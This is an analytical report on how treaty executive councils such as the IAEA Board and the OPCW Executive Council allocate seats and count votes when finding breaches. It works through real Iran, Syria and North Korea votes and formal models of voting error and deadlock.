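# Voting thresholds and seat allocation in treaty executive organs

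## Which bodies decide that a treaty has been breached

Under many treaties, a small council of states decides whether a member has broken its obligations. Such a council is an executive organ, which acts for all the treaty's members between their full meetings. Executive organs exist for nuclear energy, chemical weapons, aviation, shipping, labour and deep-sea mining. They differ considerably in size, who gets a seat and how many votes a decision takes.

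Besides the council, the organisation usually has a secretariat and a plenary. The secretariat, staffed by international civil servants, does the daily work, including inspections where the treaty provides for them. The plenary, in which every member state has a seat, meets less often than the council and elects some or all of the council's members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody uses it to make weapons, has a secretariat under a Director General, a 35-member Board of Governors as its council, and an annual General Conference as its plenary.

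Treaties differ in whether the council or the plenary ranks higher. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the bargaining over the Board's membership, records that many of the states negotiating the IAEA's Statute in 1956 wanted the General Conference to rank above the Board. The Statute nonetheless lets the Board report non-compliance to the United Nations on its own authority, while the General Conference approves the Agency's other reports to the UN. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, makes the Conference of all parties the principal organ, and the Conference took the final decision in the Syrian case. After investigators blamed Syria for chemical attacks, the Director-General had 100 days to tell the Executive Council whether Syria had met the Council's demands, as the arms control blog The Trench recounts. Syria had not, and the Conference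 suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

### A nuclear case from inspection to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The IAEA judges only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. It has no authority over the rest of the NPT (UNIDIR, *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*, 2020).

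North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. A month later it declared its nuclear material, including a little plutonium that it said it had separated in a single run in 1990. Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, described what followed in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

Inspectors' samples pointed to several reprocessing runs, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. Blix compared the two to mismatched gloves. Satellite pictures showed what looked like two waste stores, one with a hidden lower storey and the other freshly covered with earth and planted with trees. Even the first step in escalating the case took some judgement. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015), a study of every case to that date, reports that the initial difference was 60 grams of material,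 below the Agency's technical threshold of 100 grams for a discrepancy. Staff argued for some time before they told the Director General.

Blix first tried to settle the matter without the Board. He asked for an informal visit to the two sites and then, on 9 February 1993, for a special inspection, which the Agency had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea answered that the sites were military. Later that month the Board met in closed session, looked at the pictures and called for access without a vote. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board met again on 18 March, declared access "essential and urgent" and asked for a report by the end of the month. On 1 April it found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It decided to report both findings to the Security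 Council.

Findlay lists North Korea among the cases that the Security Council chose to ignore for some years. That is a little harsh, since the Council adopted a resolution in May 1993 urging North Korea to comply. But the resolution carried no penalty, and the Council imposed sanctions under its enforcement powers only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

### Article XII.C and paragraph 19

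The legal basis for this sequence is part of Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off Agency assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. Read alone, the article makes the process almost automatic. Findlay notes that its drafters had in mind the Agency's own aid projects, and that governments only later read it as covering all safeguards agreements.

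NPT safeguards agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model that the Board approved in the early 1970s and that is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 19 of the model differs from the Statute in two ways. The Board can act without establishing a breach if inspectors cannot confirm that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board's report is also optional ("may"), whereas the Statute requires it ("shall"). Before acting, the Board must weigh how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

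Most commentators take "may" to mean that the Board can choose whether to report. The UNIDIR study by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, concludes that the Board has this discretion, and Findlay reads the safeguards agreements in the same way. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, disagrees. He relies on a US review of the negotiations, according to which paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board act even when it could not reach a definitive finding of non-compliance. He argues that "may" gives the Board a power it might otherwise have lacked, and does not release it from the duty to report a breach it has found.

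Carlson's reading of the text is probably the better one, but this matters less than it seems because the duty in Article XII.C applies only to non-compliance that the Board "finds", and nothing obliges the Board to make a finding. By 2015 the secretariat had brought eight states to the Board over safeguards violations. The Board found six in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). It made no such finding for South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board regarded their breaches as very serious.

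### Finding, referral and sanction

A finding, a referral and a sanction are separate decisions. A finding is a formal decision that a state has not complied with its obligations. A referral is a decision to report that finding to another body, usually the Security Council. A sanction is a penalty. Findlay says the IAEA's lawyers dislike the word "referral" because it suggests that the Board hands the case over, when the Board and its inspectors keep working on it.

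In 1993 the Board made the finding and the referral in one resolution, but the two can also be more than a year apart. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and reported it to the Council only in September 2026. The Board does not always request action when it makes a referral. It reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", according to Findlay (2016) in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, and the Council accordingly took no action.

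The Board's own penalties are weak. It can withdraw assistance and recommend that the General Conference suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, which takes two-thirds of the members present and voting (abstentions are not counted). It has tended not to use these measures, partly for fear that the state would respond by leaving the Agency and perhaps the NPT. Heavier sanctions require the Security Council, which can impose economic measures or authorise force. Any permanent member can veto these, which is why the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rated action on Iran unlikely.

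### Why governments keep the decision

Findlay begins with sovereignty in explaining why governments do not let inspectors or judges decide whether a treaty has been breached. Inspectors know the facts better than diplomats do, and judges are more likely to be impartial, but governments drafting a treaty know that any procedure they spell out may one day apply to them. They worry about frivolous or retaliatory accusations, and they prefer to leave the consequences of a breach vague.

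There is also a more respectable reason for leaving the decision to an executive organ. The evidence is seldom overwhelming, and somebody has to decide whether to press an uncooperative state, give it time or escalate. An inspectorate that made these choices would risk the reputation for neutrality on which its work depends. Since 2003 the IAEA secretariat has avoided the word "non-compliance" in its reports on individual states. It describes breaches and failures and leaves the verdict to the Board. Findlay approves of this practice because it makes clear who is responsible.

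INFCIRC/153 largely excludes judges from deciding breaches. Paragraph 22 lets a state take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides, but it excepts findings under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes on them. Speed is presumably part of the reason for the exception, since appointing the arbitrators could alone take two months. The accused state is protected instead by its chance to answer before the Board.

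Under this arrangement, governors are reluctant to report a fellow member, so they ask for more inspections and reports, and cases drag on. Support for findings fell with each contested vote from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. Findlay takes this as evidence that the Board was becoming more politicised, though he acknowledges that the cases had also become more technical and ambiguous. States are also treated unevenly, and *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes how Iran sought to exploit the differences between the handling of its own case and those of Libya, South Korea and Egypt. Some of those differences may be defensible. Carlson attributes the South Korean and Egyptian failures to problems such as poor training and weak regulators. But member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a decision is a sound technical judgement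 or a political favour.

### Eight councils compared

Other treaties divide the work differently. The table covers the IAEA Board, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the council planned under the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force. It also covers the councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. The last entry is the UN Security Council, to which several of the others report.

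| Body | Size | How seats are filled | Ordinary voting rule | Power over breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | Outgoing Board designates states advanced in nuclear technology (13 in practice); General Conference elects 22 by region | Majority of members present and voting | Makes findings; reports to the Security Council; can withdraw assistance |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Conference elects by region, with some seats for states with large chemical industries | Two-thirds of all members on substance | Asks the state to correct the breach; recommends measures to the Conference; takes grave and urgent cases to the UN |
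| Test-ban Executive Council (planned) | 51 | Conference elects by region, at least a third of each region's seats going by treaty-relevant nuclear capability | Two-thirds of all members on substance | Approves on-site inspections; takes urgent cases to the UN |
| ICAO Council | 36 | Assembly elects for importance in air transport, contribution to air navigation facilities, and geography | Majority of all members | Reports infractions to members and the Assembly; decides disputes, subject to appeal |
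| IMO Council | 40 | Assembly elects 10 shipping states, 10 trading states and 20 others with maritime interests | Majority of members present and voting | No express power to find a breach |
| ILO Governing Body | 56 | 28 governments (10 of chief industrial importance, 18 elected), 14 employers, 14 workers | Simple majority under its own standing orders | Appoints commissions of inquiry; recommends action to the Conference |
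| Seabed Authority Council | 36 | Assembly elects from four interest groups and by geography | Consensus first; then two-thirds of members present and voting on substance, unless a majority in one chamber (a bloc of members) objects | Brings cases before a special court chamber; can recommend suspension after that chamber's ruling |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Five permanent members; General Assembly elects 10 | Nine votes, with no permanent member against on substance | Imposes binding sanctions; authorises force |

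In some of these systems, courts also have a role. A state that loses a dispute before the ICAO Council can appeal to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal, and the Seabed Council can seek a member's suspension only after a court ruling. Some decisions also fall outside the ordinary voting rule. At the OPCW, one member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, which takes a three-quarters majority according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page.

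The drafters of such a council must decide how large a majority a finding of breach needs, and whether absent and abstaining members count towards it. They must also decide who gets a seat, and whether seats are allocated by election, region, technical capability or economic weight. Two further choices are whether an accused state that sits on the council can vote in its own case, and whether one member or a group of members can block what the rest support. These choices interact. For example, a two-thirds rule protects an accused state far better when its allies hold more than a third of the seats.

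## How majorities are counted

A voting threshold consists of a required share and the total to which that share applies. On a 35-member council, a two-thirds rule requires 24 yes votes if the total is all the members. If the total is only the votes cast, two yes votes are enough if one member votes no and everyone else abstains.

### Five rules and their formulas

In these formulas, Y is the number of yes votes, N is the number of no votes, and M is the number of council members, whether or not they vote.

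| Rule | A proposal passes if | Yes votes needed on a 35-member council | Effect of abstaining or staying away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority present and voting | Y > N | Depends on the votes cast | Drops out of the count |
| Two-thirds present and voting | Y ≥ 2N | Depends on the votes cast | Drops out of the count |
| Absolute majority | Y > M/2 | 18 | Same as a no vote |
| Two-thirds of all members | Y ≥ 2M/3 | 24 | Same as a no vote |
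| Fixed number of yes votes (k) | Y ≥ k | k | Same as a no vote |

A two-thirds majority requires Y ≥ ⅔(Y + N), where Y is the number of yes votes and N is the number of no votes. This simplifies to Y ≥ 2N, so supporters need at least two yes votes for every no vote. Fractions round up, so two-thirds of 35, which is 23⅓, means 24 votes.

The size of a blocking minority also depends on the total used to calculate the majority. If two-thirds of all 35 members must vote yes, any 12 members can block a decision by voting no, abstaining or being absent. If only the votes cast count, the number needed to block depends on how many members vote yes. If 16 vote yes, nine no votes defeat the proposal under a two-thirds rule, and 16 defeat it under a simple majority rule, since a tie fails.

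### The rules in three treaties

Under Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute, each Board member has one vote, and the Board decides most questions, including findings and referrals, by "a majority of those present and voting". Setting the amount of the budget takes two-thirds of those present and voting, a larger share than the Board needs to report a state to the Security Council. The Board can decide by simple majority to require two-thirds for other questions, so a simple majority could make findings harder to adopt.

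To amend the Statute, two-thirds of the members present and voting in the General Conference must approve the change, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The second step is much harder because a government that does nothing counts against the amendment.

The OPCW also uses both totals, one in each of its two political bodies. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council decides matters of substance by "a two-thirds majority of all its members", which is 28 of 41. Procedural questions take an absolute majority, which is 21. If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, the higher threshold applies unless 28 of them decide otherwise, so 21 members cannot pass a contested matter by calling it procedural. In the Conference of all parties, two-thirds of the members present and voting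 are enough.

The choice of total decided the outcome when the Conference suspended Syria's rights in April 2021. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, and 136 of the 193 members took part, according to the news site Syria Direct. The yes votes were 85% of the yes and no votes combined, well over the required two-thirds. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, the motion would have needed 91 votes and failed by four. It also fell short of two-thirds of all members (129) and of an absolute majority (97). The drafters presumably chose the looser total for the Conference because dozens of its members do not attend, so it could hardly suspend any state under the Council's rule.

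The test-ban treaty sets a fixed number of votes for its Executive Council's most important decision, whether to approve an on-site inspection. The Council will normally need 34 of its 51 members for a decision of substance, but approving an inspection takes "at least 30 affirmative votes", according to the text in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022). (The CTBTO is the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force.) Thirty votes are about 59% of the Council, between an absolute majority of 26 and the usual 34. The Council has 96 hours from the request to decide. Once an inspection is under way, an absolute majority is enough to let the inspectors drill or to give them up to 70 days beyond the normal 60. Some other steps go ahead unless the Council votes to stop them.

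A threshold set as a share of all members can fall when a seat is vacant, while a fixed number of votes stays the same. If the OPCW Council had only 40 members, a two-thirds majority would be 27 votes, one fewer than usual. The test-ban Council would still need 30 votes for an inspection however many seats were vacant. The Security Council also requires a fixed number, nine votes, subject to the veto.

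### Abstention, absence and unpaid dues

Under the IAEA rule, a government that dislikes a resolution but does not want to defend the accused state can abstain and let the others decide. The Board's finding against Iran in September 2005 passed this way. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) records 22 votes in favour, one against, by Venezuela, and 12 abstentions, including those of Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the 12 abstentions alone would have been enough to block the resolution.

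Abstaining therefore has different effects at the IAEA and the OPCW. At the IAEA, a government that wants to defeat a finding has to vote no, and its vote soon becomes known even when the meeting is closed. At the OPCW Council it can abstain instead, which counts against the proposal as much as a no vote and probably does less harm to its diplomatic relations.

The Statute does not define "present and voting". This report uses the usual meaning in international organisations, which excludes abstentions. Including them would not change the results of the Board's recent votes on Iran, because the yes votes outnumbered the no votes and abstentions combined.

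Under all five rules, absence has the same effect as abstention as long as the body has a quorum, the number of members who must be present for it to take decisions. Article VI.E sets the Board's quorum at two-thirds of all members, which is 24. If exactly 24 governors attend, one yes vote and 23 abstentions would in principle be enough to adopt a resolution.

Opponents can block a decision by walking out and denying the Board a quorum, which is not apparent from the voting rule alone. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council with 23 votes in favour, while Russia, China and Niger stayed and voted against. If all 12 members outside the majority had walked out, the supporters would have been one short of a quorum. A single abstainer staying in the room would have been enough to defeat the walkout, which would also have held up all the Board's other business.

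The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a quorum for the Conference (a majority of the members) but none for the Council. The Council hardly needs one for decisions of substance, since these require at least 28 members to be present and vote yes.

Members can also lose their vote by not paying their contributions. Under Article XIX.A of the IAEA Statute, a member has no vote once its arrears equal or exceed its contributions due for the preceding two years. The General Conference can make an exception if the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same clause.

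This clause barred a Board member from voting on Iran at least twice in 2026. In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Venezuela "was not allowed to take part" in that vote, according to the Reuters report in the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that one member was excluded because it was in arrears, but did not name the country. When the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, one member again could not vote because of arrears, diplomats said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. They did not name the member, but it was probably Venezuela, because the Board's membership changes only at the end of the annual General Conference, which normally meets later in September.

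The lost vote did not affect the result, which was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. It could have been decisive under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members. A state that cannot vote is still a member, so the threshold would have stayed at 24 of 35, and the referral would have failed by one vote. A treaty can avoid this by calculating the share from only the members entitled to vote. Two-thirds of 34 is 22⅔, so the 23 votes in favour would have been just enough.

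### Real votes under other rules

The next table applies all five rules to four Board votes on Iran: two findings of non-compliance, the June 2026 demand and the referral. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* reports 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions in June 2025, so two of the 35 members did not vote. The fixed number is the test-ban treaty's 30 out of 51 scaled to a council of 35, which gives 20.6, rounded up to 21 votes.

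| Board vote | Yes–no–abstained–did not vote | Majority present and voting (actual rule) | Two-thirds present and voting | Absolute majority (18) | Test-ban share (21) | Two-thirds of all members (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005, finding | 22–1–12–0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 2 |
| June 2025, finding | 19–3–11–2 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 2 | Fails by 5 |
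| June 2026, demand for declaration and access | 21–3–10–1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes exactly | Fails by 3 |
| September 2026, referral | 23–3–8–1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 1 |

Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast instead of a simple majority would not have changed any of these results. The four resolutions would have needed between 15 and 18 yes votes, and each received more than it needed. Requiring a majority of all members would not have changed the results either, although the June 2025 finding would have passed by a single vote. Requiring two-thirds of all members would have defeated all four resolutions.

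No more than three members ever voted against, while between eight and 12 abstained. The difficulty of making a finding against Iran therefore depends mostly on how abstentions are counted.

The same exercise can be done in the other direction with the OPCW Council's July 2020 decision on Syria, in which the Council accepted that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria had used chemical weapons. Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, calls this the organisation's most formal finding of a violation up to then. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) lists every member's vote, with 29 in favour, three against (China, Iran and Russia) and nine abstentions.

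The Council needed 28 votes, so the decision passed with one to spare. It would also have passed under the other four rules, by wider margins. It would have needed 21 votes under an absolute majority of 41, 25 under the test-ban share, and 17 under the IAEA rule, since 32 votes were cast for or against.

The difference is larger still when supporters abstain. If two of the 29 had abstained, the decision would have failed. Under the IAEA's voting rule, 25 of them could have abstained and the remaining four would still have outvoted the three opponents, as long as the abstainers stayed in the room to keep the quorum.

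Governments bargain with the voting rule in mind, so the last column of the Iran table is not a record of what would have happened under a different rule. The sponsors of the September 2026 referral (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) had 20 more votes for than against, and no pressing reason to look for another. If they had needed 24 votes in favour, they could have softened the text, waited for another inspectors' report or offered something to one of the eight abstainers. The shortfall of one vote is therefore weak evidence that the referral would have failed. The shortfall of five in June 2025 is better evidence, because the sponsors would have had to win over nearly half of the 11 abstainers, or a few of them and both members who did not vote.

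The stricter rule would also have made it easier for Iran's supporters to defeat resolutions, because they would only have needed waverers to abstain, which is a smaller favour than voting no. Some resolutions would never have reached a vote, since sponsors usually don't call a vote they expect to lose. It is hard to know which of these effects would have been larger.

The lists of how each country voted give a little evidence on whether governments adjust their abstentions to the rule. Algeria, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa abstained both on Iran in 2005 and on Syria in 2020, although abstentions did not count in the first vote and had the same effect as no votes in the second. These four may have abstained to avoid taking sides, regardless of the effect on the result. Brazil and Mexico abstained on Iran but voted for the Syria decision. The stricter rule may have contributed to this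 change, but the votes were 15 years apart and the accusation against Syria was much graver.

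## How the threshold affects wrong findings and deadlock

A council that decides whether a state has broken a treaty can find a breach that did not happen or miss one that did. A higher voting threshold makes false findings rarer and missed breaches more common. Some missed breaches come from misreading the evidence. Others are deadlocks, in which most members believe the state broke its obligations but too few vote for the finding.

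### Nine members who judge independently

A simplified council of nine members gives a sense of the size of this trade-off. Each member studies the evidence and reaches the right answer with probability 0.7, whether or not there was a breach. Members vote as they judge, nobody abstains, and their errors are independent. If there was a breach, the chance that exactly k members vote yes is C(9,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. If there was no breach, 0.7 and 0.3 swap places. Adding the chances for every k at or above the threshold gives the two middle columns of the table.

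| Yes votes needed | Chance of finding a real breach | Chance of a false finding | Weight of exactly that many yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.004 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 377 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 2,050 |

The last column gives the strength of the evidence in a vote, calculated as (7/3)²ᵏ⁻⁹. For example, six yes votes and three no votes are 12.7 times as likely if there was a breach as if there was none.

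Raising the threshold from five votes to six removes three-quarters of the false findings but lowers the share of real breaches the council finds by 17 percentage points. Raising it to seven lowers that share by another 27 points and removes few false findings, because few remain. Under unanimity, the council misses 96 of every 100 real breaches.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often accusations are true. If a breach is as likely as not before the vote, needing six votes is better than needing five only when a false finding is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a missed breach, and needing seven is better than needing six only when a false finding is more than 12.7 times as harmful. If only one accusation in five is true, the probability of a breach is about 37% after a 5–4 vote to find one and about 76% after a 6–3 vote. An inspectorate's report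 after months of sampling is probably true more often than one time in five, but an accusation by a rival government may not be.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The result for five votes follows from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a simple majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. A majority of nine members who are each right 70% of the time is right 90% of the time, and a majority of 35 such members is right 99.4% of the time. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is right less often than a single member, and its accuracy falls as the group grows. When each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

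Under a qualified majority, a larger council finds real breaches more reliably only if each member's chance of recognising one exceeds the required share of votes. If that chance is 0.65 and the rule requires two-thirds, the council's success rate falls towards zero as it grows. If the chance is 0.7, just above the two-thirds threshold, a council of 35 that needs 24 votes finds 65% of real breaches. The two-thirds rule also cuts that council's false findings from about six in a thousand under a simple majority to about three in a million. If large councils consisted of independent judges, there would be little reason to require more than a simple majority.

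### Three blocs of three

Governments often vote with their regional group or their allies. Suppose the nine members form three blocs of three, each bloc votes as one, and each is right with probability 0.7. The number of yes votes can only be zero, three, six or nine, so a threshold of five and a threshold of six both require the votes of two blocs. The chance of finding a real breach is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 0.78, and the chance of finding a breach that did not occur is 0.22.

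Raising the threshold from five to six therefore has no effect. At seven, the council needs the third bloc, and the chance of finding a real breach drops to 0.34 and the chance of a false finding to 0.027. Both chances are the same at eight and nine. The chance of a false finding is then about the same as it was with independent members and a threshold of six, but the council finds less than half as many real breaches.

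Counting each government separately overstates the evidence when several of them follow the same lead. Six votes from two blocs have a weight of only 2.3, the same as a 5–4 vote among independent members, and nine votes from three blocs have the weight of a 6–3 vote.

Bloc voting does much less damage if the members of a bloc pool their judgements first. If each bloc adopts the majority view of its three independent members, it is right with probability 0.78. A threshold of two blocs out of three then finds 88% of real breaches, with a 12% chance of a false finding. This is nearly as good as nine separate votes. The damage comes from members who copy a leading government without examining the evidence themselves.

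Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models an extreme case of dependent votes. In the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in Talmudic law, a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. The model assumes a small chance that an outside power controls the whole bench and obtains a unanimous conviction whatever the facts. For the nine members here, a 1% chance of such control would cut the weight of nine yes votes from 2,050 to about five. A 6–3 vote would carry much more weight, because even one dissent rules out such control.

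No treaty council should adopt the Sanhedrin's rule on this basis. Pressure seldom reaches every government, and it can favour the accused as easily as the accuser. But votes to find a breach are better evidence of one when they come from states that usually oppose each other than when the same number come from allies.

### Members who vote on interest

Both versions of the model assume that every member or bloc tries to get the answer right, but some governments will support an ally or oppose a rival whatever the inspectors report. Suppose three of the nine members always vote no and the other six judge independently as before. With five votes needed, the council finds only 42% of real breaches. With seven needed, it finds none, because the three can block any finding.

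If the three always vote yes instead, a five-vote rule gives false findings in 58% of cases with no breach. To find 74% of real breaches with 7% false findings in both situations, the council would need a threshold of four votes when the three protect the accused and seven when they oppose it. But a treaty has to fix one threshold years before anyone knows who the accused will be or which of its friends and enemies will have seats.

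*The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) provides some evidence on how far alliances influence decisions in international organisations, though it concerns money. It uses data on contributions, voting power and spending in more than 60 organisations from 1920 to 2024. Countries closely aligned with the G7, the group of seven large Western-aligned economies, received 67% of the International Monetary Fund's lending, although they had only 6% of the developing world's population. At the UN, where votes do not depend on contributions, only about 20% of funds went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council. Druschke and Nievas describe a consistent pattern but do not claim that alignment is the cause. A vote on a breach may be less open to such influence than a loan, since inspectors' evidence constrains it, but the assumption that governments judge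 independently is clearly a strong one.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring unanimity can make wrongful convictions more likely, even when every juror wants the right verdict, so it may not be the safest rule for an accused state. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts who assumes this has happened will think so many others are unlikely to be wrong, and may vote to convict as well.

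In the nine-member council, eight honest yes votes are about 880 times as likely if there was a breach as if there wasn't, which easily outweighs one member's doubts. But if every member with doubts reasons this way, the yes votes become weaker evidence of a breach. In equilibrium, where no member gains by changing strategy alone, members with doubts vote yes about 77% of the time, assuming that a breach is as likely as not beforehand and both mistakes are equally bad.

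| Yes votes needed | Honest voting: real breach found / false finding | Strategic voting: real breach found / false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.73 / 0.025 | 0.80 / 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.04 / 0.00002 | 0.52 / 0.20 |

With strategic voters, unanimity leads to more false findings and more deadlock than a simple majority. The chance of a false finding under unanimity also rises with the number of members, from 0.14 with three to 0.20 with nine and 0.22 with 35.

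This result depends on jurors voting once without conferring. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either limited discussion or the possibility of a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, either addition makes honest voting an equilibrium, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Both additions seem realistic for a treaty council. Its members talk for weeks before a vote, and a failed resolution can come back at the next meeting, so failure is closer to a mistrial than to an acquittal.

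However, discussion helps only if members report their views honestly, and an ally of the accused has little reason to. Such a government votes no regardless of what the other votes imply about the evidence. The main danger of unanimity for treaty councils is therefore probably deadlock, with wrongful findings by over-trusting members a much smaller one.

### The costs of deciding and of losing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules without assuming that there is a right answer. A higher threshold increases the effort needed to reach a decision, since supporters must win over more members and the last few can hold out for concessions. It also reduces the harm to outvoted members, which disappears under unanimity because nobody can be outvoted. The best rule minimizes the total of this effort and harm, so it will differ from one kind of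 decision to another.

A higher threshold for finding a breach makes delay, watered-down resolutions and unanswered breaches more likely, but it also helps protect states from unfair condemnation by a hostile majority. That protection doesn't reach every state when a small council decides for a large membership. Most members of the IAEA, for example, have no seat on its Board, so even unanimity would protect only states with a seat or a friend on the Board.

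Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design a rule that is both efficient and fair to members, and secondarily because of the great powers. In passages quoted in Forethought's informal review, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they use the same two costs to predict that groups of similar states will accept lower thresholds, as will states that give more weight to the future, which tend to be rich. It follows that clubs of rich states should have the lowest thresholds. The OECD and NATO, both made up largely of rich states, require unanimity, so this prediction needs at least some qualification.

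### Rules that states will keep without enforcement

An outvoted government can refuse to go along, whereas a court can make the losing party comply. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rules states would follow without being forced to. In the working-paper version (Maggi and Morelli 2003), a group votes on a long series of proposals for joint action, which works only if every member takes part. Supporters gain from the action and opponents lose. Members choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, so they all want the one with the highest average gain.

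Suppose that in a group of nine, each supporter of an action gains 0.5 and each opponent loses 0.8. With six supporters, the total gain is 3.0 and the three opponents lose 2.4, so the action is worthwhile. With five supporters, the total gain is 2.5 and the four opponents lose 3.2, so the action is not worthwhile and the best threshold is six.

An outvoted member can save 0.8 by staying out, but in the model the others then stop cooperating for good. It takes part only if

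0.8 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

where U is the average gain per member from each decision, and δ, the discount factor, is what one unit of benefit at the next decision is worth today. If members support each proposal independently with probability 0.7, U is about 0.15, and the condition holds when δ is at least 0.84. With less patient governments the six-vote rule collapses. Unanimity survives because nobody ever has to act against its own interest, but it yields only 0.02 per decision.

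A compromise threshold of seven is even harder to sustain. An outvoted member still saves 0.8 by staying out, but the average gain falls to 0.13, so δ must be at least 0.86. Maggi and Morelli prove that the best rule states will keep is always either unanimity or the rule they would choose with full enforcement. Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members' preferences are similar. For a middle range of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes questions and a majority on technical ones.

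The requirement that everyone take part fits some treaty decisions much better than others. Sanctions often fail if a major trading partner refuses to join, but a finding of breach needs no action by the states that voted against it. The model therefore gives little reason to require unanimity for findings. This difference may help explain the IAEA's apparently odd choice of a higher threshold for the budget than for reporting a state to the Security Council, since every member has to pay its share of the budget, even if it voted no.

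The assumption that members do not know which side they will be on is also doubtful in cases of breach. A state that has a secret weapons programme, or whose close ally has one, knows which rule it prefers. Maggi and Morelli also assume that members are identical when they choose the rule. A later article, *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022), keeps the problem of enforcement but lets countries differ in income, military power and natural resources.

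### Evidence from datasets of voting rules

The largest comparison of this kind, Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015), supports part of the theory. It covers the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those that met its definition. It classifies each rule as unanimous, majoritarian or weighted (some states have more votes than others). About 45% of the organisations used majority rule, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, by Forethought's rounding of the paper's figures.

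Blake and Payton then used a regression to estimate how the choice of rule varied with an organisation's size, subject and founders. With five founding members and no special features, the estimated chance of unanimity was about 50%. It fell to about 25% with 15 members and almost to zero above 40. A focus on international security raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Both results are consistent with Maggi and Morelli, who expect unanimity in small organisations and on high-stakes questions. Both are also consistent with governments simply fearing gridlock in large groups and valuing a veto on security, so they do not favour the enforcement theory over that explanation.

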